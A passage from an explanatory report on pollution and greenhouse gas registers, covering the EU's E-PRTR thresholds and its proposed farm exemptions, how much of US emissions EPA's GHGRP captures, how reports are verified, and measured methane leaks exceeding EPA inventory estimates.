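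Reporting by smaller units could reduce coverage if the thresholds stayed the same. Suppose a company runs two installations on one site and each releases 70 tonnes of nitrogen oxides. The facility's total of 140 tonnes exceeds the 100-tonne threshold, so it reports under the E-PRTR, but neither installation exceeds the threshold on its own. A temporary clause requires an installation to report if its facility meets the conditions. The clause expires when revised thresholds take effect, and unless those are lower, the two installations could drop out of the register.

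The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to review the pollutants and thresholds by 31 December 2025. The Commission can change the list through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months, or four if either asks for more time. This is much quicker than passing a new regulation.

The 2024 regulation itself added three pollutants to the list. The European Parliament's *Industrial Emissions Portal*, a summary of the law, lists them as the pesticide dicofol and two types of PFAS, a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. Each has a threshold of 1 kilogram a year for air, water and land. In its threshold review, the Commission had to consider whether the PFAS thresholds should be lower. At least every five years, it must also review how the whole regulation is working.

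Operators start collecting the new data in January 2027. National governments have until the end of November 2028 to send the reports for 2027 to the Commission, which then has a month to publish them. A pollutant release in early 2027 may therefore not become public until almost two years later.

### The proposed exemption for farms

In December 2025, before any site had reported under the regulation, the European Commission proposed to amend it as part of a package to reduce paperwork under environmental laws. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would exempt livestock and fish farms from reporting their use of water, energy and raw materials, but would not change the thresholds for pollutants.

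National governments could also excuse these farms from reporting waste, pollutants in waste water, production and operating hours, if they could get the information in other ways. The current regulation already lets governments calculate farms' pollutant releases for them. The Commission estimated that the changes would save €70 million and have a negligible effect on the environment.

The argument for the proposal is that farmers may lack the staff and equipment to produce figures that a government can estimate from agricultural statistics. But these estimates lose detail, because an estimate based on the number and type of animals gives similar results for two similar farms even if one is much better run. The proposal also does not require governments to replace the missing figures for water and energy, so the Portal may have no data on these for individual farms.

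National governments largely agreed with the Commission. Their negotiating position of 24 June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the exemptions. It added that a government need not use the optional ones if it would be too much work for the government to gather the information itself.

Parliament and the Council were still negotiating in mid-October 2026, according to the automated legislation tracker BILL's page *Simplification of some requirements and reduction of administrative burden*. On 1 December they reached a deal on another part of the package, about small packaging producers (Council of the EU, *Simplification*, 2026), but there was still no sign of a deal about the Portal. The first reporting year starts on 1 January 2027, so farms may have to begin it without knowing whether they need to record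 their water and energy use.

A separate dispute could change which farms are in the register. In September 2026 the European Parliament's agriculture committee called for raising the farm thresholds in the emissions directive to 40,000 places for poultry, 2,000 for fattening pigs and 750 for sows, as the Spanish farming news site Agrodigital reported in *La ganadería europea evita la directiva de emisiones industriales* (2026). This was an opinion for the environment committee and did not change the law. But because the Portal regulation borrows its farm thresholds from the directive, raising them there would probably remove farms from the register as well. Borrowing thresholds saves operators from learning two sets of rules, but changes to permit rules can then affect how much the public learns about pollution.

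### One number or a list

A single CO2e threshold is simpler to describe, and an operator can compare its total with one number. The European list has 94 pollutants, with up to three thresholds for each. An operator needs to check only the pollutants its processes could release, and many small sites fall below the capacity threshold and don't have to check any. But a site that burns several fuels or makes chemicals may have to estimate dozens of releases to find out which ones it must report.

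The list can account for different kinds of harm. Ten kilograms of mercury is a significant release, but mercury isn't counted in a CO2e total, so a threshold based on warming would not cover it. Location also matters for many of these pollutants, unlike for greenhouse gases. Nitrogen oxides, for example, do more damage next to a city than far out at sea.

For greenhouse gases alone, the European thresholds are inconsistent. Converted with the factors EPA uses, they are equivalent to:

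| Gas | European threshold (tonnes) | Equivalent (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Methane | 100 | 2,800 |
| Nitrous oxide | 10 | 2,650 |
| Sulphur hexafluoride | 0.05 | 1,175 |

Europe's threshold for carbon dioxide is four times EPA's, while its threshold for methane is about a ninth of EPA's. A European site can emit 90,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide without reporting it, but must report slightly more than 100 tonnes of methane, which causes only about 3 percent as much warming. These thresholds make sense if the aim is to record most emissions of each gas, because methane comes from smaller sources than carbon dioxide does, but they make less sense for finding the sites that contribute most to climate change.

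Separate thresholds can also miss a site that is just below several of them. A plant that emitted 99,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 99 tonnes of methane and 9.9 tonnes of nitrous oxide would report none of the three. Together they come to about 104,400 tonnes of CO2e, more than four times EPA's threshold.

A single total has the opposite weakness, because it can obscure a large release of one gas. A gas field emitting 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 800 tonnes of methane would total 24,400 tonnes of CO2e, just under the 25,000-tonne threshold. In Europe it would meet the capacity condition whatever its size, and its methane emissions would be eight times the European threshold for that gas. A regulator looking for methane leaks would learn more from the European rule.

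A list of separate thresholds is harder to keep up to date than a single CO2e threshold. EPA can update its CO2e total by changing the warming factors, but no similar calculation gives the right threshold for mercury or benzene. For each pollutant, the Commission needs evidence on how releases are spread among sites, including those too small to report. The register alone cannot provide that evidence because sites don't have to report releases below the thresholds.

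## Measuring what share of emissions is captured

EPA says the GHGRP covers 85 to 90 percent of US greenhouse gas emissions, a figure that combines reports from direct emitters and suppliers. For 2023, the latest year EPA has published, 7,544 direct emitters reported 2,578.6 million tonnes of CO2e, according to EPA's *2023 GHGRP Overview Report* (2024), which EPA describes as about half of all US emissions. The rest of the coverage comes from 995 suppliers, whose products cause emissions in cars, homes and small businesses.

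### The direct share

EPA's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* puts the country's gross emissions for 2023 at 6,197.3 million tonnes, before subtracting the carbon that forests and soils absorb. EPA prepared this inventory but did not release it. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, hosts a copy.

Direct share = 2,578.6 ÷ 6,197.3 = 41.6 percent

The GHGRP data for 2023 still use a methane factor of 25, while the inventory uses 28. Converting the reported methane to the newer factor adds about 22 million tonnes and raises the share to 42 percent.

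"About half" is therefore too high. It would be right as a share of net emissions, since direct reports equal 49 percent of the 5,257.4 million tonnes left after subtracting what forests and soils absorb. EPA doesn't give this as the reason for its figure, and net emissions are a poor denominator because faster forest growth would raise measured coverage even if no new sites reported.

The claim may be old. In January 2021, EPA put direct emissions at about 3 billion tonnes, or 50 percent of the national total. Direct emitters last reported close to that much in 2018, when it was only 44 percent of the country's emissions by EPA's own totals.

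### Why the two totals cannot be added

Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* that suppliers reported 4,650 million tonnes in 2023. Adding the direct reports brings the total to about 7,230 million tonnes, or 117 percent of the country's total emissions.

An invented example shows how this happens. A gas company supplies a town with gas that releases 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned. A glassworks burns enough of it to release 40,000 tonnes, and homes and shops burn the rest. The glassworks releases another 10,000 tonnes from its raw materials. Farms around the town emit methane and nitrous oxide equivalent to 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but don't report these emissions.

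| Source | Actual emissions (tonnes CO2e) | In the glassworks' report | In the gas company's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas burned at the glassworks | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Raw materials at the glassworks | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Gas burned in homes and shops | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Farms | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 130,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The two reports add up to 150,000 tonnes, which is 115 percent of the town's emissions even though the farms are missing. Subtracting the 40,000 tonnes that appear in both leaves 110,000, so the reports cover 85 percent of the town's emissions.

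Making the same correction for the whole country requires knowing how much of the suppliers' fuel went to sites that also report. Products that caused no emissions that year must also be removed, such as oil made into plastic or the gas in a new refrigerator, which may take years to leak.

### Rebuilding the 85 to 90 percent

A way around the double counting is to start from the inventory and ask which of its parts appear in at least one set of reports. The inventory's breakdown of emissions for 2023 gives these approximate figures:

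| Part of US emissions | Million tonnes CO2e | Share of gross total |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that report directly | 2,580 | 42% |
| Carbon dioxide from transport | 1,780 | 29% |
| Carbon dioxide from fuel burned in homes and commercial buildings | 550 | 9% |
| Hydrofluorocarbons, used mainly in cooling equipment | 190 | 3% |
| Total | 5,100 | 82% |

EPA gets data on the last three parts from suppliers. The total is a little uncertain because some large universities report directly and also count as commercial buildings. The total also leaves out fuel burned at factories below the threshold, which would add a few percent at most.

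The gases that fuel suppliers don't account for also limit the maximum coverage. The next table compares directly reported emissions with the inventory, using the inventory's warming factors for methane and nitrous oxide.

| Gas | Direct reports, 2023 (million tonnes CO2e) | National total | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 2,370 | 4,918 | 48% |
| Methane | 205 | 687 | 30% |
| Nitrous oxide | 16 | 387 | 4% |
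| Fluorinated gases | 10 | 205 | 5% |

About 850 million tonnes of methane and nitrous oxide are missing from the direct reports. Fuel suppliers' reports cover very little of this because they deal almost entirely with carbon dioxide. The missing amount is 14 percent of the national total, so even if the two sets of reports captured every tonne of the other gases, coverage could not be much above 86 percent. The bottom of EPA's range is therefore plausible for 2023, but 90 percent looks too high.

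Supplier reports are an efficient way to reach this figure, because fewer than 1,000 suppliers add about as much coverage as 7,544 direct emitters. Barrett and colleagues found that ownership is also more concentrated among suppliers. Ten owners accounted for 53 percent of supplier emissions, compared with 23 percent for the top ten owners of direct emitters.

But a supplier's report does not show where customers burned the fuel or in what equipment. If the food-processing plant from earlier cut its emissions to 20,000 tonnes and eventually stopped reporting, the gas it burned would still be in its supplier's figures. National coverage would barely change, but EPA would no longer have any data on the plant's boilers. The 42 percent figure is therefore more relevant to a regulator who wants to set limits on boilers.

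### What is missing

Farming accounts for much of the gap. EPA's *GHGRP and the U.S. Inventory of Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* lists agriculture and land use among the sectors that do not have to report. A refinery's supplier report covers the diesel in a farmer's tractor, but neither set of reports covers the methane from cattle or the nitrous oxide from fertilised soil, which is why the nitrous oxide share is so low.

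The reports leave out land use, but this does not lower the coverage figures above because the inventory's gross total also excludes it. In 2023 land use emitted about 61 million tonnes of methane and nitrous oxide, while forests and soils absorbed about 1,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The reports leave out some emissions from sites below the threshold. Suppliers report the carbon dioxide from the gas and oil they supply, but not methane leaks or carbon dioxide from raw materials. The supplier categories include liquid fuels made from coal but not coal itself, so emissions from coal burned at a small site can be missing from both the site reports and the supplier reports.

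The sizes of the reporting sites suggest how much the threshold matters. In 2023, 633 sites emitted more than a million tonnes each. They made up 8 percent of direct emitters and produced 66 percent of direct emissions, or 28 percent of the national total. Another 1,279 sites reported less than 25,000 tonnes each, either because their industry has no threshold or because they had not been below the threshold long enough to stop reporting. Together they emitted at most 32 million tonnes, about half a percent of the national total.

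Another 3,414 sites reported between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes. Given the number of sites in each size band, their combined emissions must have been between 126 and 251 million tonnes, or 2 to 4 percent of the national total. EPA's 2009 estimate for this group was 89 million tonnes, but it left out oil and gas systems and several other industries that joined later. A threshold of 100,000 tonnes would therefore have reduced coverage by somewhat more than EPA expected, but still by only a few percent.

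### Coverage by sector

The national average hides large differences between sectors.

| Sector | Direct reports for 2023 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants | 1,320 sites, 1,472 million tonnes | Close to complete |
| Cement, lime, ammonia and aluminium | All plants report, apart from any that have qualified to leave | Close to complete |
| Oil and gas systems | 2,298 sites, 322 million tonnes | Unknown |
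| Transport | None for vehicles | Nearly all, through fuel suppliers |
| Homes and commercial buildings | Few | Most fuel use, through suppliers |
| Livestock and farm soils | None | None |

Power plants reported 1,472 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2023, slightly more than the roughly 1,410 million tonnes listed in the inventory for electricity used in homes, commercial buildings and industry. Coverage cannot exceed 100 percent, so the two sources must define the power sector differently. Still, the closeness of the totals suggests that few large power plants are missing from the reported data. EPA's *GHGRP Emissions Trends* similarly describes coverage of many of the largest industries as "nearly complete".

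EPA could not say what share of oil and gas emissions was reported. Its help-desk answer *What percentage of emissions from petroleum and natural gas systems are reported* explained that emissions below the threshold were difficult to quantify. It also warned that small operations might have different kinds of equipment from large ones, which makes it risky to extrapolate from the sites that report. An agency can count the limited number of plants in a cement industry, but oil and gas emissions come from wells, pipelines, compressors and storage tanks, and much of the methane leaks out without passing through a chimney or a meter.

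The inventory does not fully solve this problem, because EPA uses the reports to prepare it. For petroleum systems, EPA takes emissions, activity data and emission factors from the GHGRP. An emission factor is the average release per unit of activity, such as tonnes of methane per well. Suppose large operators report half of their true leaks per well and EPA applies the same rate to small operators' wells. The reported total and the national total will both be half their true values, so the coverage share will be the same as if the reports were accurate. A coverage share measures how much of the total comes from sites that report, so it cannot be used to detect under-reporting by those sites.

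### Why the direct share is falling

The direct share has fallen steadily since 2011.

| Year | Direct emissions (million tonnes CO2e) | National total (million tonnes CO2e) | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 3,318 | 6,972 | 47.6% |
| 2015 | 3,058 | 6,812 | 44.9% |
| 2019 | 2,862 | 6,648 | 43.0% |
| 2022 | 2,697 | 6,411 | 42.1% |
| 2023 | 2,579 | 6,258 | 41.2% |

The national totals here are about 1 percent higher than the gross figures. For 2022, EPA's *Trends in Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Removals* (2024) gives a gross total of 6,343 million tonnes, while EPA's comparison with the GHGRP uses 6,411. The difference roughly equals the methane and nitrous oxide emissions from land use, so the 2023 row includes them too.

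Coverage declined because power plants emitted less. Their emissions fell by 750 million tonnes between 2011 and 2023, slightly more than the fall in all direct emissions. Power plants, which have nearly complete coverage, therefore made up a smaller share of total emissions, while the share from transport and farming, which don't report directly, grew. EPA had not relaxed the rule, and operators had not stopped complying.

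A rule change can increase coverage. In 2016, operators of gas-gathering systems and long-distance gas pipelines began to report, and reported emissions from oil and gas rose from 236 to 277 million tonnes in one year. Much of that increase was existing pollution that had not been reported before. Late and corrected reports also change the figures slightly. EPA's *GHGRP 2022* originally listed 7,586 direct emitters for 2022, and EPA later raised the number to 7,616.

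### Europe, pollutant by pollutant

Europe's register, the E-PRTR, needs a separate coverage figure for each pollutant, and these figures vary widely. More than 34,000 sites in 33 countries reported to it in the late 2010s, according to the European Environment Agency's *A decade of industrial pollution data*. For air pollutants, the denominator is total emissions from national inventories, which the agency combines each year into an official EU submission under the United Nations air pollution convention.

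The EEA's figures on industry's share of total emissions set a rough upper limit on what the register can capture. EEA's *Industrial pollution* gives these shares for 2017, counting energy supply, mining, manufacturing and waste management as industry:

| Pollutant | Industry's share of total emissions |
|---|---|
| Sulphur oxides | More than half |
| Volatile organic compounds other than methane | More than half |
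| Greenhouse gases | More than half |
| Nitrogen oxides | More than a quarter |
| Fine particles (PM10) | More than a quarter |
| Carbon monoxide | More than a quarter |

The register's own share is lower, because it leaves out industrial releases below the thresholds:

Register's share of all emissions = industry's share × share of industrial emissions above the thresholds

If industry emitted 30 percent of a country's nitrogen oxides and the thresholds met the EU's goal of capturing 90 percent of industrial emissions, the register would cover 27 percent of the country's total nitrogen oxide emissions.

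Coverage is highest when a few large sites release most of a pollutant. Sulphur oxides come mainly from burning coal in power plants, which are large enough to exceed the threshold easily. Mercury emissions are also fairly concentrated. The iron and steel industry, with about 250 sites in the register, produced 11 percent of all mercury emissions to air across the EEA's 33 member countries in 2016. Nitrogen oxides and fine particles come from large sites too, but also from millions of vehicles and home heating systems, none of which report.

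Industry accounts for a large share of volatile organic compound emissions, but the register could miss much of what the EEA counts as industrial. These compounds include the vapours from paints and solvents, and many workshops that use these products are too small to report.

Ammonia is the clearest case of low coverage. Most of it comes from manure and fertiliser on farms, but the register includes only large pig and poultry farms, leaving out cattle farms and the ammonia that rises from fields. *Pollutants of the PRTR* (2025), a review by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, shows that sites in the German register released about 14,000 tonnes of ammonia to air in 2023, about three-quarters of it from 493 livestock sites.

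Those sites released an average of 22 tonnes each, only about twice the 10-tonne threshold. When the average is so close to the threshold, many more sites probably lie just below it. By contrast, three German chemical plants released 261 tonnes to air of 1,2-dichloroethane, a chemical used to make PVC plastic. Their average was 87 times the threshold. A few small sources may be missing, but they are unlikely to change the total much. Comparing the average release with the threshold is useful when no inventory exists for a pollutant, though it can't reveal emissions from activities that are not on the register's list.

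For many substances, the share of emissions captured cannot be calculated because the E-PRTR does not cover them. The register covers 91 pollutants, while companies had registered more than 22,600 chemicals for use in the EU by 2019. The EEA noted that the register concentrates on pollutants of historical importance and lacks data on newer ones.

Register coverage in Europe has probably fallen for some air pollutants, as it has for US direct emissions. Industrial emissions of sulphur oxides fell by 54 percent between 2007 and 2017, and those of nitrogen oxides fell by more than a third. *Europe's industrial footprint* (2026), which combined several air pollutants into one index, found that large industrial sites have improved faster than the wider economy since 2007. It found less progress on greenhouse gases.

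The register can also exaggerate a decline, because a release that falls just below its threshold may disappear from the data. EEA's *Explore by pollutant* warns that reports from Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania and several other countries are incomplete for 2023 and 2024, so an apparent drop in European emissions in those years may partly reflect missing data.

### How to judge a coverage claim

Four checks are enough to test most claims about the share of emissions captured. The US data for 2024 provide an example. EPA has not published them, but the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, obtained them through a freedom of information request. Its *2024 Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* puts direct emissions at 2.69 billion tonnes.

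1. Name the quantity. Find out whether the figure counts direct emissions, supplied products or both, and which gases and warming factors it uses. The 2024 figure covers direct emissions only and uses newer warming factors than EPA's 2023 figure of 2.58 billion.
2. Find the denominator. It should describe the same year, territory and gases as the reports, and it should be clear whether it is gross or net. EPA has released no inventory for 2024. Dividing by the 2023 gross total gives 43 percent, but that mixes two years and is only a rough guide.
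3. Remove double counting. Direct reports from separate sites should not overlap, so the 2024 figure needs no correction. Adding that year's supplier reports would create the same overlap as in the glassworks example.
4. Recalculate the trend on one basis. The published totals seem to show a rise of about 110 million tonnes from 2023 to 2024, but the Environmental Integrity Project describes the change as a slight fall. The new methane factor accounts for only about 22 million tonnes of the difference, so the two totals probably differ in some other way too. Until someone recalculates both years with the same factors and the same set of sources, they cannot show whether emissions or coverage went up or down.

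## Checking that reports are true

Coverage figures depend on the reports being accurate. EPA tries to ensure accuracy by prescribing how each type of site must calculate its emissions and then checking what the sites send in. This works well for carbon dioxide from burning fuel but has worked badly for methane from oil and gas.

### Calculation methods

EPA has four methods, called tiers, for calculating emissions from boilers and other fuel-burning equipment. A site must state which tier it used for each type of fuel, according to *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, EPA's list of the data that sites must submit.

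| Tier | What the site measures | What it takes from EPA's tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount of fuel burned | Heat content of the fuel, and carbon dioxide per unit of heat |
| 2 | Amount of fuel burned and its heat content | Carbon dioxide per unit of heat |
| 3 | Amount of fuel burned and its carbon content | Nothing |
| 4 | Carbon dioxide in the chimney, continuously | Nothing |

The food-processing plant described earlier burns about 478 million cubic feet of gas a year. Under tier 1, its owner multiplies that volume by a standard heat content of 1,026 Btu per cubic foot and by the standard factor of 53.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu, which gives 26,000 tonnes. If tests showed that the gas contained 1,046 Btu per cubic foot, tier 2 would give about 26,500 tonnes.

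The two answers differ by only 2 percent because nearly all the carbon in the gas turns into carbon dioxide when it burns. Anyone who knows how much fuel the plant bought can estimate its emissions fairly accurately.

Companies can generally choose among several methods and may switch from one year to the next, as EPA's *What is the GHGRP?* explains. A switch can change a site's reported emissions even if nothing at the site has changed, so anyone studying a trend should check which method produced each year's figure.

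### A report's path through EPA

Companies enter their data in an online system that runs automated checks as they type. Most checks only produce a warning, and the company can submit the report anyway. A few block submission until the company fixes a critical error, such as an empty field. A company representative then certifies that the report is true, accurate and complete.

EPA runs more complex checks after the report arrives. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Report Verification* (2017) describes five kinds:

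- Range checks look for impossible or unlikely values, such as more than 8,784 operating hours in a year.
- Statistical checks compare a site with similar sites to find outliers.
- Algorithm checks test whether related figures agree, for example whether four quarters add up to the annual total.
- Outside data checks compare the report with other records, such as what the company told the Department of Energy.
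- Year-to-year checks look for sudden changes at the same site.

Suppose someone at the food plant types 47.8 million cubic feet of gas instead of 478 million. The plant's reported emissions drop to 2,600 tonnes, and the year-to-year check flags the report. An EPA employee reviews the flag and contacts the owner, who must either explain why the figure is right or correct it and resubmit the report.

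These checks are good at finding typing errors, wrong units and missing equipment. They are much less likely to find an error that repeats every year. If the plant's gas meter always read 5 percent low, its figures would be consistent with each other and close to those of similar plants. EPA would probably need outside data or a site visit to find the error.

EPA planned from the start to audit selected sites in person, using its own staff, state officials or contractors, but it did not expect to visit every site every year. Each site keeps a monitoring plan, which auditors can compare with the actual instruments and procedures.

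Some figures in an emissions calculation are commercially sensitive, such as how much raw material a plant uses. In 2014 EPA introduced an alternative electronic verification method for 23 parts of the rule. A company enters the sensitive figures in EPA's software, which checks them and calculates the emissions without storing the inputs. This protects trade secrets but leaves EPA with less raw data to examine later.

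A company that breaks the reporting rule violates the Clean Air Act, and each day counts as a separate violation. Violations include failing to report, failing to keep records and using a calculation method that the rule doesn't allow. But a company that correctly applies a permitted method complies with the rule, even if the method produces a very inaccurate figure.

### Why EPA does the checking itself

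In 2009 EPA decided to have companies certify their own reports and to check the reports itself. It had also considered relying on certification alone or making companies hire outside auditors.

Most of the companies that would have to report supported this choice, largely because outside auditors would cost them more. Other commenters wanted auditors. They pointed out that California and the European emissions trading system already required auditors, who had found errors in other programmes. Some doubted that EPA would have time to check so many reports. A smaller group thought a programme that didn't require anyone to cut emissions needed no independent check.

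EPA rejected self-certification alone because it expected it to produce inconsistent data that neither officials nor the public would trust. It argued against outside auditors mainly on practical grounds. Audits would take three to six months after the first submission, and EPA would still have to check that the reports were consistent with each other. The agency would also need to write audit procedures, accredit the auditors and screen them for conflicts of interest, since each company would choose and pay its own. Auditing about 10,000 reporters every year would cost a substantial amount in total.

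Some of these arguments were stronger in 2009 than they are now. Setting up an accreditation system would have delayed the first reports, but most of that work only has to be done once. EPA has a more lasting advantage because it sees every report. If a cement plant's emissions per tonne of cement are half the industry average, an auditor who visits only that plant may not notice, but EPA should catch it with statistical checks.

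EPA modelled its approach on the Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants and lets them trade allowances. Companies in that programme also certify their own data, and EPA checks the data electronically and audits the outliers. Companies have money at stake in those reports, yet EPA considers the reports highly reliable without privately hired auditors. One reason is that most plants measure their emissions continuously, which leaves less room for error than calculating them. EPA acknowledged that outside auditors could also produce accurate data and might suit other kinds of programme better.

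### How European authorities check theirs

Under the E-PRTR, operators are responsible for the quality of their data, and national or regional authorities must assess whether it is complete, consistent and credible. Operators must keep the underlying records for five years. They must also state whether they measured, calculated or estimated each release, so users can tell a measured mercury figure from an estimated one.

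The authorities have an advantage over EPA because many of them also issue the sites' permits. An official who receives a report from the coal-fired heating plant described earlier may already have its monitoring results for nitrogen oxides, and can compare the two. But checks may be stricter in some countries than in others.

The heating plant's carbon dioxide is checked separately under the emissions trading system, which requires the operator to have an accredited independent auditor verify its annual emissions before it surrenders allowances. At €70 per allowance, under-reporting by 1,000 tonnes would save the operator €70,000, so there is more reason to pay for an audit of these emissions than of a figure that only goes into a register.

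### When the method is wrong

An auditor checks whether a company followed the prescribed method. Audits would not have solved the problem with reported methane emissions from oil and gas, because the methods themselves were often inaccurate.

A well site has hundreds of valves, connectors, tanks and other parts that can leak. Measuring them all continuously would be very expensive. For many of these sources, companies instead counted their equipment and multiplied the count by a default emission factor, an average leak rate measured elsewhere.

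A few large leaks produce much of the methane. Suppose two companies have 500 wells each. Ten of company B's wells have faulty tanks and leak 200 tonnes of methane a year each. Every other well leaks 1 tonne, so the true total for the two companies is 2,990 tonnes a year.

To set the factor, researchers measure 50 of the 1,000 wells, chosen at random. There is about a 60 percent chance that they miss all ten bad wells and conclude that the average is 1 tonne. If they include one bad well, they get an average of about 5 tonnes, which is too high. A small sample can therefore err in either direction, but it will most likely give an estimate that is far too low.

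| | True emissions (tonnes) | Reported with a factor of 1 tonne | Reported with the true average of 2.99 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 500 | 500 | 1,495 |
| Company B | 2,490 | 500 | 1,495 |
| Total | 2,990 | 1,000 | 2,990 |

More measurements would correct the total but not the individual reports. If both companies used the true average as their default factor, company A would report three times its real emissions, and company B would still report much less than it emits. If company B repaired all ten tanks, its reported emissions would stay the same. A default factor can therefore be adequate for a national estimate but useless for comparing companies or rewarding repairs.

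The evidence from real equipment is similar. *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production* (Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues, 2021) collected about 3,700 measurements of individual components from six field studies. It repeatedly drew random samples from these measurements, including the rare large leaks, to estimate emissions from about a million wells. It estimated that US production sites emitted 6.6 million tonnes of methane in 2015, compared with 3.6 million in EPA's national inventory.

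Leaks and venting from storage tanks accounted for 2.3 million tonnes of the difference, and other equipment leaks for 1.4 million. Emissions from some smaller sources were lower than EPA had estimated. Some of the data behind EPA's factors dated from the 1990s. Rutherford and colleagues concluded that multiplying factors by counts can give a good national total if the data behind the factors include enough large leaks.

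### What measurements from outside the fence found

Researchers can also measure a whole site or region from the outside, without knowing which part is leaking. In 2018 Alvarez and colleagues combined ground and aircraft measurements from several US oil and gas regions. They estimated that the industry emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, 60 percent more than in EPA's inventory, as *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* recounts. EPA later lowered its estimate for 2015, which widened the gap to 70 percent.

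Later studies covered far more sites. *US oil and gas system emissions* (Sherwin and colleagues, 2024) used about a million aerial measurements of individual sites from 15 campaigns over six regions. Aircraft miss small leaks, so the researchers estimated those with simulations. The regions lost between 0.75 and 9.63 percent of the gas they produced. The weighted average was 2.95 percent, roughly three times the rate in the national inventory.

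For *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (2026), MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues mapped total emissions by flying a methane-sensing instrument, MethaneAIR, at about 12 kilometres over 12 regions that produced 70 percent of the country's onshore oil and gas. They calculated from 32 flights between June and October 2023 that oil and gas sites in these regions emitted 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year, or 1.6 percent of the gas produced. EPA's figure for the same regions was 1.6 million tonnes, about a fifth as much.

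The loss rate is lower than Sherwin and colleagues found, partly because the two studies covered different regions. The regions they covered produced 52 percent of the country's onshore oil but only 29 percent of its gas, and oil regions tend to lose a larger share of the gas that comes up with the oil.

The fivefold gap does not mean that national emissions are five times EPA's estimate. EPA placed another 6.1 million tonnes outside the areas MacKay and colleagues mapped, even though those places produced only 30 percent of the oil and gas. If that figure were right, the national total would be:

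7.9 + 6.1 = 14.0 million tonnes, compared with EPA's 1.6 + 6.1 = 7.7 million

National emissions would then be 1.8 times EPA's estimate. But EPA may have assigned too much methane to the unmapped areas by using average factors that don't fit every region, in which case the national gap would be smaller. Either way, the 7.9 million tonnes from the mapped areas alone slightly exceeds EPA's total for the whole onshore industry.

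Satellite data gave similar results. Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, analysed images that the MethaneSAT satellite took between May 2024 and May 2025. In the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, the largest US oil region, they estimated that oil and gas sites emitted 408 tonnes of methane an hour (95 percent confidence interval 303 to 516), four times the figure in EPA's inventory. Their estimates were also four times the inventory figure for the Eagle Ford region of Texas and twice the figure for California's San Joaquin region.

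When Gizmodo asked EPA about the satellite findings for *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America’s Biggest Oil Field*, the agency's press office replied that the findings did not cover the same period as any methane data EPA had published. That is true, since the regional inventory estimates were for 2020. Emissions may have changed since then, but MacKay and colleagues thought such changes were unlikely to explain gaps this large.

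The measurements also have weaknesses. Each daytime flight lasts about two hours, and researchers mapped some regions only once. They have to subtract methane from farms, landfills and coal mines to isolate the oil and gas industry's share. The Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for methane cuts, launched MethaneSAT and employs several of the researchers on both 2026 studies.

Measurements of single sites can be wrong too. *Evaluating Development of Empirical Estimates* (2024) compared whole-facility measurements with intensive ground surveys at facilities that process and move gas. In three of four comparisons where the results differed, the ground survey did not conclusively show why. The researchers concluded that the whole-facility methods are sometimes wrong for unknown reasons, and warned that this matters for any programme that uses them to set fees or penalties.

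Those doubts matter less for regional totals. Aircraft, satellites, towers and ground surveys have different sources of error, and the 2026 studies found that their results mostly agreed with earlier measurements of the same regions. There is therefore strong evidence that EPA's inventory is too low for the major producing regions, but a single overflight of one company's site is much weaker evidence about that company.

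### Gaps in the reports and gaps in the inventory

The studies above show errors in the national inventory, not in companies' reports to the GHGRP, which leaves out small operators by design. To find errors in the reports, researchers need to compare measurements with what particular companies reported, or look at a source so large that missing operators can't explain the difference between measured and reported emissions.

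RMI, an energy research organisation, describes a comparison of the first kind. Researchers used remote sensing to estimate how much methane operators in the Permian emitted relative to their production. The measured rates, which included only very large leaks, averaged more than six times what the operators had reported to the GHGRP. The threshold cannot explain that difference, because these companies did report.

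In California, for example, many oil wells release the gas that comes up with the oil through an open pipe, and this source barely appears in the reports. For *Quantifying Methane Emissions from Oil Fields in the Central Valley of CA*, Finnegan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured 172 wells in two oil fields near Bakersfield between 2022 and 2024. Wells with an open pipe emitted an average of 1.26 kilograms of methane an hour, about a hundred times as much as wells with equipment to collect the gas. The highest-emitting 5.7 percent of wells accounted for at least half of the total emissions.

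Operators in the whole San Joaquin basin reported 61 tons of methane from this source for 2023. At the average rate Finnegan and colleagues measured, one open well emits 11 tonnes a year, so six would exceed the basin's reported total. The two fields have more than 2,000 active wells, and 43 percent of those the researchers surveyed had no collection equipment.

Part of this gap may come from operators below the threshold. The GHGRP counts all the wells that one company operates in a basin together, so a large producer cannot avoid reporting by having many small sites, but a company with few wells may not have to report. Lowering the threshold would make those companies report, but it would not correct the figures of companies that already do.

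Because EPA uses GHGRP data to prepare the inventory, better methods for company reports would improve both.

### The 2024 revision of subpart W

EPA's *Subpart W Rulemaking Resources* lists twelve amendments between 2011 and 2016. Several gave companies more time or flexibility to set up monitoring, while others added new sources or changed how companies calculated emissions. The next amendment came in May 2024, six years after Alvarez and colleagues published their findings.

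Congress ordered that revision in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the same law that created the methane charge. The law gave EPA two years to make the reports rely on empirical data and reflect companies' total methane emissions. It also required EPA to let companies submit their own measurements.

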